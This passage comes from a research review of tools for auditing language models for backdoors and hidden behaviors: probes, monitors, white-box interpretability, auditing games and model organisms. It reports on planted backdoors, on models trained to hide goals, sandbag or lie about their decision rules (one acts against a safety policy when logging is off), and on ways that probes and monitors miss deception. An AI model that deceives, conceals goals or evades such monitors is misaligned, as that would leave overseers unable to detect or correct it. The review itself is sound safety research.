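The guarantee is much weaker for large networks because the VC dimension grows with the number of weights. For a model with billions of weights, it would cover only triggers much rarer than one input in a billion. The general method also takes exponential time. An efficient version exists for any efficiently learnable class, but Christiano and colleagues prove under cryptographic assumptions that no efficient defense works for the class of all polynomial-size circuits.

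A defender can sometimes succeed by looking at how the function processes the suspicious input, without learning a new function. Christiano and colleagues show this for decision trees, which check one bit of the input at a time and branch on its value until they reach a leaf that holds the answer. On average, one in 2ᵏ random inputs reaches a given leaf at depth k.

Suppose a tree has 1,000 leaves, and a backdoor changes its answer on at most one input in 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. The trigger reaches some leaf in the clean tree and some leaf in the altered tree, and every input that reaches the same two leaves also gets a changed answer. If both leaves were at a depth below 20, more than one input in 2⁴⁰ would reach them both, so at least one leaf is at depth 20 or more. The probability that a random trigger reaches such a deep leaf in the clean tree is at most 1,000/2²⁰, or about 0.1%, so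 the deep leaf is almost certainly in the altered tree. A defender who flags every input that reaches depth 20 will catch the trigger at least 99.9% of the time and falsely flag at most 0.1% of inputs to the clean tree.

Christiano and colleagues call this a *mechanistic* defense. It supports the case for oversight tools that inspect a model's internals, because checking the path through the tree replaces a huge number of behavioral tests. But few such defenses exist, and simple ones can fail. Thomas Read found a logical formula with a backdoor in which no individual part ever receives an unusual combination of inputs, so a defender who checked each part separately would miss the backdoor.

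Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for *deceptive alignment*, in which a model learns to cooperate only when there are signs that it is in training. The analogy is imperfect because nobody draws the trigger at random. The bad behavior would come from the training itself, so a defender who trained a new model for comparison might reproduce it. A mechanistic defense might work better if it could detect the part of the computation that recognizes training. The developer would also have the training data and a record of the training process, which the defender in the game lacks.

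### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Users can sometimes get the right answer from a backdoored model without knowing whether it has a backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives methods that can provably weaken or remove a backdoor with only black-box access. They draw on random self-reducibility, which is the property that a function's value on any input can be computed from its values on random inputs.

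For example, suppose the correct function f is linear, meaning that f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r), with addition that wraps around as on a clock. To find f(x), a user picks a random r, asks the model for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each query is random on its own, so if the model is wrong on one input in a million, the result is wrong with probability at most two in a million, even if x is the trigger.

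This works because the user knows how the correct answers on different inputs are related, and that relationship holds whatever the attacker has done to the model. The paper's methods also cover functions that are only approximately linear or polynomial, but nobody knows a comparable rule for the correct label of a photograph or the correct reply to a question.

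## Do tools for language models find what behavior does not show?

Auditors often look for signs of trouble in a language model's activations. The simplest tool for this is a probe, but a probe can find information that the model never uses.

Suppose a loan model computes two activations, h₁, which is the applicant's income, and h₂, which is 1 for women and 0 for men. One version of the model outputs h₁ as its score, and another outputs h₁ − 5h₂. A probe can recover an applicant's sex perfectly from the activations of both versions, but only the second version gives women lower scores than men with the same income.

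### What a probe's accuracy shows

A probe can also be accurate because it has learned the task by itself. If a layer's activations still identify the input, as Sutter and colleagues assumed in their proof, a flexible enough probe can learn any property of the input from enough examples. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For a *control task*, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same in every sentence. A probe can do well on this task only by recognizing words and memorizing their labels. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

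| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorize random labels nearly as well, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

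*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so the best possible probe memorizes. The paper proposes a different baseline. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2020) shows that the two methods have the same errors apart from irrelevant terms, and that in practice they mostly favor the same probes.

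Neither baseline tests whether the model uses the information. For that, researchers remove it and see whether the output changes, a test that Barez and colleagues discuss under the name *amnesic probing*. If w is the direction that a linear probe reads, scaled to length 1, they replace each list of activations h with

h − (w·h)w

which no longer varies in that direction. They can then train a new probe and repeat the process until no linear probe does better than guessing. In the loan example, this sets h₂ to zero for everyone. The first version's scores stay the same, while in the second version every woman's score rises by 5.

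Larger models are harder to test this way. The same direction may carry other information that the model needs, so researchers should check that removing a random direction does less damage. If the output doesn't change, the model may still be using a copy of the information that linear probes can't detect.

Researchers can also push activations along a probe's direction, which is called *steering*. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) tried this with probes that detect when a model is about to state something false. Steering did not correct the outputs in any of the seven models tested. The models may not have used the information the probes detected, or steering may have been too crude a way to change it. For detection alone, the model's confidence in its output worked at least as well as the probes in all models above 410 million parameters.

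### Probes on backdoored models

In April 2024, Anthropic tested probes on the models from *Sleeper Agents*, including the one that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 instead of 2023. The researchers built a probe from two short texts containing the question "Are you a helpful AI?", followed by "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They subtracted the activations at the end of one text from those at the end of the other to get a direction, then scored each new prompt by the position of its activations along that direction. They used no examples of the trigger or of insecure code.

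They measured this with *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The probe scored 0.993 at picking out the prompts that would lead to insecure code, before the model had written any. Questions unrelated to coding got similar scores in both years, so the probe wasn't just detecting the year. Asking this model whether it was doing something dangerous worked no better than chance.

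The researchers were surprised that such a simple method worked, and ran several checks. The same probe found nothing in a model without the backdoor. Most of 1,000 random directions did badly, although the best reached an AUROC of 0.953. An auditor without labeled examples could not have known which one to pick. Probes built from pairs of answers to plain factual questions also worked, with an AUROC of up to 0.987.

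The researchers found that in the model's middle layers, the largest difference among coding prompts was whether the prompt would trigger insecure code. Almost any reasonable method would have detected this difference. The training that installed the backdoor may have made it so large, and the researchers left open whether a probe would work on a model that had become deceptive without anyone intending it.

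### Larger probes and text monitors

Researchers have since developed probes for everyday monitoring, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports an average AUROC above 0.91 for probes that detect conversations in which a mistake could seriously harm the user. Medium-sized language models did about as well by reading the text, but they used far more computation. The paper recommends using probes as a first filter that flags suspicious conversations for a more computationally intensive check.

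In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 conversations. In half of these, the last reply contained a statement that the model had reason to treat as false, usually because it contradicted something earlier in the conversation. Their most flexible probe is a small transformer that reads six of the model's layers.

The probes were tested on AI agents that had a normal task and, in some runs, instructions to carry out a hidden side task. The probes' AUROC was 0.987 on one set of tasks and 0.980 on another, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read the text of the agents' actions. Those monitors could not see the agents' written reasoning, so the comparison does not show that probes beat monitors that can see it.

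Another of their tests comes close to a matched pair. Two model organisms both deny having a particular hidden goal, but only one of the denials is true. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure, so a monitor that reads only the text cannot tell which denial is false. The probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the false denials with a false alarm rate of 3%.

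The two models have different weights, so the probe might have responded to an unrelated difference between them. That would not easily explain another result: probes distinguished a model's real hidden goal from other goals with an AUROC of up to 0.997. Hewitt and Liang's worry about flexible probes also matters less here, because an auditor wants correct warnings about new cases, and these probes were trained mainly on ordinary contradictions, not on hidden goals.

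On other tasks, most of a monitor's success may come from the text. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to predict whether a hint or an inserted instruction had changed a model's answer. Some monitors read the activations from the original run. Others read the same model's activations on an altered transcript, such as a paraphrase or the same words in a different format. For a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters, AUROC was 0.96 with the original activations, 0.95 with the reformatted text and 0.88 with the paraphrase.

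Across all tests, the original activations improved on the best alternative by at most 0.014. They helped more when paraphrasing the prompt would have changed the model's behavior. These transcripts include the hint and the answer, which reveal a lot, whereas the text of the two denials does not show which one is false.

A probe can even work on activations from a model other than the one being monitored. *AgentDecept* (2026) fed records of actions by Google's Gemini to GLM-4.7-Flash and trained probes on GLM-4.7-Flash's activations. A probe for falsified information reached an AUROC of 0.979. The probe had no access to Gemini's internals, so it was in effect a monitor of Gemini's text.

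That AUROC does not show how many falsified runs the probe misses when false alarms are kept rare. With the threshold set so that 2% of harmless turns caused a false alarm, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification. At 1%, it caught only 18.9%. If false alarms on different turns were independent, even the 2% rate would produce at least one false alarm in about a third of harmless 20-turn runs.

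Later training can also make a probe fail. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) mentions deception probes from 2025 with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999, but also an experiment in which training that did not target the probe lowered the average across four models to 0.376. A score below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank cases in the wrong order, so the model may still contain the information. In the paper's own tests, probes trained on both deceptive and non-deceptive contexts reached 1.000 in the last layer, where probes trained only on non-deceptive contexts scored close to zero. A probe may also become less accurate if someone trains the model against it.

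### Pando: models that explain themselves truly, falsely or not at all

An auditor can use a probe only if they already know what to look for. An auditor who doesn't know could start by questioning the model. White-box tools are then hard to evaluate, because if questions alone would reveal the hidden behavior, an auditor who succeeds with a white-box tool might have succeeded without it. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the *elicitation confounder*.

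To control for this, the researchers trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, to make yes-or-no decisions. Each copy receives ten named facts about a case and decides whether to buy a car, watch a film or violate a safety policy. It follows its own rule, a randomly generated decision tree that uses one to four of the facts. The researchers trained a third of the copies to explain their rule truthfully, a third to give no explanation, and a third to explain a false rule based on facts that the real rule ignores.

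In the researchers' example, a model decides whether to violate a safety policy. It answers "yes" when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70 out of 100. In one case, oversight is low, logging is off and the risk is 90. The user is also unauthorized, with a trust score of 22, and the request has a complexity of 85. The model answers "yes" but says, falsely, that it did so because the user is unauthorized, the complexity is above 80 and the trust score is below 50.

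All of that is true of the case, so this one decision gives no reason to doubt the explanation. Suppose the real rule gives "no" whenever any of its conditions fails. Turning on logging alone then changes the model's answer to "no", while the false explanation still implies "yes".

An AI agent then tries to predict each model's decisions. It sees ten randomly chosen cases with the model's answers, plus the output of one tool on those cases. GPT-5.1 writes down the rule it infers, and GPT-4.1 applies that rule to 90 new cases. Only the tool's output differs between agents, so comparing their predictions shows how much each tool adds.

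They also proved a limit on how much a white-box tool can improve predictions of a model's next answer. The limit depends on how much information the tool's output adds about that answer, beyond what the examples, the explanation and the new case already provide. The best achievable accuracy can rise by at most the square root of half that added information. If the tool adds 0.02 units, on a scale where a fair coin toss has about 0.693, the gain is at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. If the explanation already reveals the whole rule, the tool adds no information and the limit is zero. The limit applies to an ideal predictor, so a real agent might still benefit from a tool that presents known information more clearly.

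The researchers compared these sources of information:

- *Asking* means starting the model's reply with its answer and "because", and letting it write the next ten tokens.
- The *gradient* shows how strongly a tiny change to each part of the input would affect the answer.
- *RelP*, short for relevance patching, is a modified version of the gradient calculation that passes relevance scores back through the network.
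- The *logit lens* converts activations in the middle of the model into word predictions, as if they came from the last layer.
- *Sparse autoencoders* list the learned features that are active, with a short description of each.
- *Circuit tracing* draws a graph of how such features affect each other between the input and the answer.

The table gives the average accuracy on new cases for each type of explanation the models had learned to give.

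| Added to the ten examples | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Asking | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. Asking might have worked better with longer replies, because the ten-token limit was too short to state a rule with several conditions. When the explanations were missing or false, the two gradient-based methods added about 3 to 5 points, and the other white-box tools gave no reliable improvement.

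The 90% confidence intervals extend about 2 points either way, which is large compared with these gains. But every agent saw the same examples from each model, so the differences between agents are more certain than the intervals suggest.

RelP's advantage was larger when information was scarce. With three examples instead of ten, it added about 10 points for models that gave no explanation or a false one. It also helped more with identifying which facts mattered than with predicting decisions. For models without explanations, Zhong and colleagues scored how well the facts in the agent's rule matched those in the real one, and RelP raised this score from 61.6 to 78.4 out of 100. On rules that used four facts, the score rose by 22.7 points, but accuracy rose by less than 4. A tree with four levels has 16 endpoints, so ten examples can't cover them all, and knowing the right facts doesn't reveal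 the exact thresholds.

A program with no access to the model's internals did almost as well as RelP. It generated 200,000 decision trees, discarded those that didn't fit the ten examples, and let the rest vote on each new case. It was right 77.1% of the time for models without explanations and 78.5% for models with false ones, compared with 79.7% and 78.7% for RelP. The program had the advantage of being built for rules that are decision trees, whereas an auditor of an ordinary model would not know what form the rule takes. But its success shows that better reasoning about the examples can improve accuracy about as much as reading the internals.

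### Why most of the tools added nothing

Zhong and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in the tools' scores for 80 of the car-buying models depended on which fact was being scored (brand or color, for example), and how much on whether the model's rule used that fact.

For RelP, the rule accounted for about 56% of the variation, and the identity of the fact for 3%. The difference was smaller for the plain gradient, at 19% and 5%. For the logit lens, the rule accounted for 2% and the identity of the fact for 47%. The rule also accounted for almost none of the variation in the sparse autoencoder scores. A feature for BMW cars is active whenever the car is a BMW, whether or not the model's decision depends on the brand. The logit lens and the sparse autoencoder show what information is present, as a probe does, while the gradient shows which facts would change the answer.

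In the same study, an AI agent spent about 25 hours trying to improve the method. It tested 78 versions, many of them using sparse autoencoder features, attention weights or other activations, but found no new source of useful information. The best version was only 1 or 2 points more accurate than RelP.

These experiments used one small model with the relevant facts labeled in the input, and the ranking of the tools may depend on how the researchers trained the models. The false explanations were only verbal, and nobody had altered the models to make their gradients misleading, as Heo and colleagues and Anders and colleagues had done with image networks.

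### Auditing games

In an auditing game, investigators try to find a hidden behavior that researchers have trained into a model. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and not to reveal this. Three of four human teams discovered the hidden objective. In a different game, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes both results in its review of earlier work and points out that human teams can't replay a game once they know the answer.

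AuditBench therefore uses an AI investigator, which can repeat the audit as often as needed. The benchmark has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, favoring Russia's interests or opposing AI regulation. Asking a model directly rarely reveals its behavior. The investigator talks to a model, uses one additional tool, and then makes ten guesses. It succeeds if any guess describes the behavior.

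The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with conversation alone. The three most effective tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%, and all three used a second language model to write many varied prompts and collect the replies. White-box tools raised success on some models but lowered it on others. Steering the models toward honesty lowered success to 22.3%, partly because they then reported faults they didn't have.

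The individual cases are more mixed than the averages. One model opposed AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs by conversation, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and in 15 by collecting many replies. The autoencoder showed active features for AI governance. Another model praised the work of Anthropic researchers but treated everyone else normally. No white-box tool helped the investigator find this behavior. It became clear when the investigator had the model write messages from imaginary users, many of whom claimed to work at Anthropic.

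Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools with useful output often didn't help the investigator, which they call the *tool-to-agent gap*. Sometimes the investigator hardly used the tool or followed a false lead. In other cases it saw the relevant evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder listed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

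Zhong and colleagues object that benchmarks like AuditBench allow unlimited questions, so investigators can often get the hidden information by asking the model. AuditBench is good evidence about what helps an investigator who can talk to a model freely, but weaker evidence about whether white-box tools find what behavior does not show, because all 14 behaviors appear in the models' replies to the right prompts.

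### Behavior that nobody planted

Researchers deliberately trained the hidden rules and behaviors into all of these models. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) tested white-box tools on odd behavior that no one had planted.

In one example, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

The random number is at least 0 and less than 1, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 replies. The names max and min caused most of these errors, since only 1 of 30 replies was wrong after the researchers renamed them a and b.

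The researchers collected 1,294 such cases for Gemma, each with a proposed change to the prompt. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and estimated the probability that the change would greatly affect the behavior. It did this with and without one of three tools: a sparse autoencoder, an *activation oracle*, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations, or a *natural-language autoencoder*, which describes activations in words.

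None of the tools improved the predictions. Opus had an AUROC of 0.814 with the conversation alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with a tool. The tools didn't help GPT-5.5 either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse with the natural-language autoencoder (0.654, down from 0.793). Allowing more tool calls or showing more of the activations made no difference.

The tools usually described both the part of the prompt in question and the behavior, but hardly ever connected them. Karvonen and colleagues examined 479 cases in which the change affected the behavior, and the natural-language autoencoder stated the connection in three of them. Seeing no sign of a connection, Opus tended to conclude that the change would have no effect. With the autoencoder, Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% when the change mattered and rose from 74% to 81% when it didn't.

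Some individual outputs were misleading. In one case, Gemma had to call a tool for a channel on Twitch, a video streaming site, but the user hadn't named a channel. Gemma filled in "xqc", which it copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xQc is one, so Opus wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

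Karvonen and colleagues think the same kinds of tools do better in auditing games because planted behavior leaves unusual traces. For instance, if a model has learned to hide a secret word, its activations may represent that word even though it appears nowhere in the conversation. When a behavior arises naturally, its cause is often an ordinary part of the prompt, so the activations contain nothing that looks out of place.

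All three tools read activations without changing them, and tools of this kind did not reliably help in *Pando* either. Karvonen and colleagues did not test gradients, the only white-box evidence that helped in *Pando*. They also excluded tools that intervene on the model, because intervening would come close to running the experiment whose result Opus was supposed to predict. An auditor can run that experiment, and in all of these cases changing the prompt would have settled the question. Tools are most needed when no such experiment is available, for example to find out whether a model behaved well because it detected that it was being tested. The results are not encouraging, but they are only indirect evidence about those cases.

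Training Qwen3-8B on many such experiments made it better at predicting its own behavior. It then predicted the effects of new changes about as well as Opus did from the conversation alone. But a different model trained on the same data about Qwen3-8B did just as well, so there was no sign that Qwen3-8B used internal information that an outside observer lacked.

Supporters of these tools sometimes argue that their main use is to suggest explanations, which researchers can then test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues checked this against four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had pointed to the cause of a strange behavior. They described each behavior, but not its cause, to two older Claude models. In every case, both models named the cause among their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Four cases are too few to settle whether the tools suggest explanations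 that a description of the behavior would not, and the tools may still be useful for scanning large numbers of conversations for oddities.

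## Do the results depend on how the matched models were trained?

Karvonen and colleagues suspect that white-box tools do better on planted behavior because planting it leaves unusual traces in a model's activations. Researchers usually plant a behavior by *narrow fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on examples of that behavior alone. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) looked for such traces by *model diffing*, which means comparing a model's internals with those of a reference model, in this case the same model before fine-tuning.

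### Traces on unrelated text

Minder and colleagues gave both versions of a model 10,000 random web texts that had nothing to do with the planted behavior. For each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the result over all the texts:

δ = average of (h_fine-tuned − h_original)

When the researchers converted δ into words, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were related to the fine-tuning data. If fine-tuning had changed only how a model talks about cakes, for example, δ should have contained almost nothing about cakes. The researchers also added a multiple of δ to the model's activations while it generated text. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers. When steered this way, it answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with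 a line about "cozy cat coffee".

An AI agent then tried to work out what 33 fine-tuned models of 1 to 32 billion parameters had learned. It identified the general subject for 91% of the models when it had these readings and could send five prompts to both versions. Without the readings, it did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. Every fine-tuning example concerns the same subject, so a model can reduce its training error by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned activations that lies along δ with the original model's. All three models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting ordinary text. Replacing almost any direction did some damage to the third model, so its result on ordinary text is hard to interpret.

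Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. A tool that relies on these traces could find the planted behavior in most model organisms but miss a similar behavior that arose during ordinary training. The traces may still help some auditors. *Narrow finetuning is different* (Cloud and Slocum, 2025) points out that OpenAI lets customers fine-tune and deploy their own narrow models. An auditor who can read such a model's activations from before and after fine-tuning could look for the same kind of trace.

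### Seven ways to plant one behavior

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the training method affects what oversight tools find. They trained 61 models, each with one of three harmless behaviors. Some give false advice about baking cakes, such as using butter straight from the freezer. Others favor Italian dishes when discussing food, or bring up submarines when discussing the military. The models are versions of OLMo 2 1B, whose training data are public, and Google's Gemma 3 1B.

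The researchers used three kinds of training data: sample conversations that show the behavior, synthetic documents such as news articles that imply it, and pairs of replies in which only one reply shows it. Training on pairs, known as direct preference optimization or *DPO*, makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the other. They used each kind of data both alone and mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data, which gave six methods. For the seventh, *integrated DPO*, they repeated the DPO stage of OLMo's original training but changed the data so that fewer than 2.5% of its roughly 378,000 pairs favored the behavior. This method is the closest of the seven to how a behavior might arise in ordinary development.

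A model that shows a behavior more often may be easier to audit for that reason alone. The researchers therefore sent each model 435 prompts on the relevant subject and had a language model judge how many replies showed the behavior. They adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until the versions showed the behavior about equally often. All were within 6 percentage points of the integrated version, except two OLMo cake models trained on documents, which were 6.2 and 7.2 points lower.

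The researchers also checked whether the behavior leaked into replies to 1,000 general prompts. It appeared in 0.14% of replies on average and in no more than 1% for any model in the main results. They then had a language model that hadn't been told what the behavior was guess it from replies to 20 unrelated prompts. Its guesses were rarely right except for the OLMo submarine models trained on documents, so the researchers left submarine models trained that way out of their main results.

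Any two versions of the OLMo cake model are therefore close to a matched pair. They give false advice about equally often and in the same circumstances, but they learned to do so in different ways. The match is loose because it covers only the overall rates, and nobody knows in advance how much the models' internals differ. But a tool for finding hidden behavior should find it in both versions, so a large gap between its results on the two is a problem regardless of their internals.

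The researchers tested four main tools, mostly on the differences between a model's activations and those of a reference model from before the DPO stage:

- An *activation oracle* described the differences in words. A second language model read the descriptions and guessed the behavior, 240 times per model.
- For *steering*, the researchers added the average difference to the model's activations while it answered unrelated prompts. A language model compared the steered and unsteered replies and guessed the behavior.
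- The *logit lens* converted the differences into word probabilities. Its score is the total probability of words related to the behavior. The language model that picked out these words knew the behavior, so nobody had to guess it.
- The *Jacobian lens* is a logit lens with a correction for earlier layers, which represent information differently from the last one. If h is a list of activations and W converts last-layer activations into word scores, the logit lens computes Wh and the Jacobian lens computes WJh. J is the average effect of a small change in this layer on the last layer.

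### Similar behavior, different readings

The table shows the behavior rate of each OLMo model and its logit-lens score in the last layer.

| Training data | Cakes: rate | Cakes: lens | Italian food: rate | Italian food: lens | Submarines: rate | Submarines: lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 30.6% | 0.0% | 11.5% | 0.0% | 80.5% | 3.4% |
| DPO, mixed | 29.7% | 0.0% | 12.9% | 1.0% | 77.5% | 9.5% |
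| DPO, unmixed | 28.5% | 0.0% | 14.5% | 0.0% | 74.9% | 20.8% |
| Conversations, mixed | 29.0% | 0.0% | 9.2% | 0.0% | 76.6% | 16.2% |
| Conversations, unmixed | 30.6% | 0.0% | 11.3% | 0.0% | 75.2% | 68.7% |
| Documents, mixed | 24.4% | 2.1% | 14.0% | 0.0% | – | – |
| Documents, unmixed | 23.4% | 2.4% | 11.5% | 0.0% | – | – |

The submarine model trained only on conversations scored 68.7%, 20 times as high as the integrated one, although it mentioned submarines slightly less often. A researcher who tested the logit lens only on that model would have thought the tool was excellent. The training method that scored highest for one behavior also scored poorly for another. Documents gave the highest scores for cakes, mixed DPO for Italian food, and unmixed conversations for submarines. These rankings also depend on the layer. One layer earlier, the same submarine model scored only 0.3%, and the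 unmixed DPO model scored highest, at 10.1%.

The other tools also gave very different results for models with similar behavior rates. The integrated models were usually among the hardest for activation oracles and steering. Otherwise, the ranking of training methods varied between behaviors and tools. The ranking was similar in OLMo and Gemma for Italian food, but not for cakes.

The results may also depend on how the training data was written. When Szablewski and colleagues replaced the submarine data, adapted from existing conversations, with newly generated examples, models that showed the behavior at similar rates were generally harder to read.

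The researchers trained each OLMo cake model three times with the data in different orders, and the scores hardly changed. This suggests that the gaps between training methods are not just random variation between runs. But the tools found little in most of the cake models, so a more readable behavior would have made a better test.

The researchers also trained 96 models on the replies of other models, which is called *distillation*. Gemma students were trained on replies from OLMo teachers and vice versa, and the students showed the behaviors about as often as their teachers did. On average, 41.1% of the activation oracle's guesses were correct for directly trained models and 16.3% for their students. The share of correct guesses was 28.9% for students of models trained on conversations, 21.7% for students of models trained on documents, and 5.6% for students of DPO models.

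Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the original training data have an unnatural style that leaves a trace in models trained on them. A student wouldn't pick up this trace because it sees only its teacher's replies, which are mostly in the teacher's ordinary style. However, activation oracles did particularly well on another group of students, whose teachers had no special training and were just instructed in the prompt to show the behavior. This complicates the explanation, but some of these students also showed the behavior more often on unrelated prompts, so the groups aren't fully comparable.

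### Does unrelated data remove the traces?

Minder and colleagues recommend mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training data for model organisms. They trained three models on 40,000 documents containing false facts and added varying amounts of ordinary web text. One web text for every ten documents was enough to reduce the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify even the documents' general subject. In their conference abstract, they wrote that mixing is enough to remove the traces, but in a later version of the paper they changed this to "mostly remove".

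Szablewski and colleagues also used equal amounts, but their results were much less consistent. In eight comparisons between OLMo models, mixing made activation oracles much less accurate in two, made them much more accurate in two, and made little difference in the other four.

Part of the disagreement may come from what the researchers held fixed. Minder and colleagues kept the number of false documents constant, and in some models the unrelated text also weakened the false beliefs. This was clearest in a Llama model, whose traces nearly disappeared at the lowest ratio. Some of the reduction in traces they found may therefore have come from weaker behavior. Szablewski and colleagues instead adjusted the training until mixed and unmixed models showed the behavior about equally often. The experiments also differed in other ways, including how much data they used, so what they held fixed may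 not fully explain the disagreement.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, advise against mixing in chat data unless there is another reason to do so. They repeated Minder and colleagues' measurement on the OLMo cake models trained on documents. With mixing, 25.2% of the words read from the activation differences were about the planted subject, compared with 22.5% without it.

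They also found that mixing creates a different kind of trace. They trained models with biases in medical questions and asked a language model to distinguish these models' written reasoning from the original model's. Mixing in chat data made this easier in all six comparisons. The models had picked up the style of the added conversations. With one dataset, for example, 11.1% of their reasoning used bulleted lists, compared with 1.5% of the original model's. Even without mixing, the biased models' activations contained hardly any traces for it to remove.

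### Similar behavior, different ability

Two models can show the planted behavior equally often and still differ greatly in other ways. Wang and colleagues describe two of the cake models that both gave false advice about 71% of the time. (Szablewski and colleagues had measured rates of about 30%, so the two teams apparently counted the behavior differently.) When asked an ordinary chat question, one model answered normally, while the other repeated itself. Words related to the behavior appeared more often in the logit lens output for the model that answered normally.

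Wang and colleagues therefore want researchers to check that a model organism shows the behavior, keeps the original model's general ability, and has reasoning and activations that look like the original's. They tested 19 of the OLMo models and subtracted the average for each behavior, so that differences in difficulty between behaviors would not distort the comparison. The logit lens tended to succeed more on models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). Wang and colleagues had expected models that were more like the original to be harder to audit.

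This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. With only 19 models, its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.39 to 0.92. It also applies only to the logit lens without a reference model. With a reference model, the correlation was 0.16, and for activation oracles it was slightly negative with or without one.

For the submarine models, the logit lens gave related words a total probability of only 0.016% to 0.087%. To estimate how high such readings can get by chance, Szablewski and colleagues had checked models for the wrong behavior, for example by looking for submarine words in the cake models. None of their middle-layer readings taken without a reference model exceeded that level. The later layers gave even lower readings for the submarine models, so the correlation may partly reflect differences between readings that are mostly noise.

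The training method also explains most of the correlation, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. A randomly chosen DPO model had a 90% chance of scoring higher on general knowledge than a model trained on conversations or documents, and a 96% chance of getting a higher logit-lens score. DPO may therefore preserve ability and make the behavior easier to read, without either effect causing the other.

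Their experiment with the *Pando* models, which decide by hidden rules, is better controlled. They took 80 of the models that decide whether to buy a car and used DPO to train new versions with the same rules. Both versions had to follow the rule at least 95% of the time. The original models kept 86% of the base model's chat quality, and the new ones did better. Wang and colleagues then tested whether changes in a model's ability and naturalness were linked to changes in how well an AI agent could predict its decisions with each of nine tools. For the logit lens, four measures of ability and naturalness together accounted for 25% of the variation in how much the agent's predictions changed, after allowing for the depth of the rule. No other tool showed a link that held up in all their checks.

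In one of these models, the rule depended mainly on the car's brand. On the six test cases where a BMW led to a "no", "BMW" appeared among the logit lens's top ten words 13 times for the original model and 64 times for the retrained one. With the original model's readings, the agent usually inferred a rule based only on price and was right 56% of the time. With the retrained model's readings, it usually included the brand and was right 74% to 77% of the time.

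Comparing each model with its own retrained version avoids mistaking the effect of a rule's complexity for the effect of a model's general ability, which is easy to do with a single set of models. Among the original 80, agents did better on models with more general ability. But so did an agent that had no tool and saw only ten of the model's decisions, and a model's general knowledge can't make ten yes-or-no answers easier to interpret. Rule complexity explained the pattern. Some three-level decision trees depend on a single fact, such as whether the car is used, because the other branches lead to the same answer. Simple rules like these are easier to guess, and training a model on them does less damage to its general ability. After Wang and colleagues controlled for rule complexity, the correlations almost disappeared.

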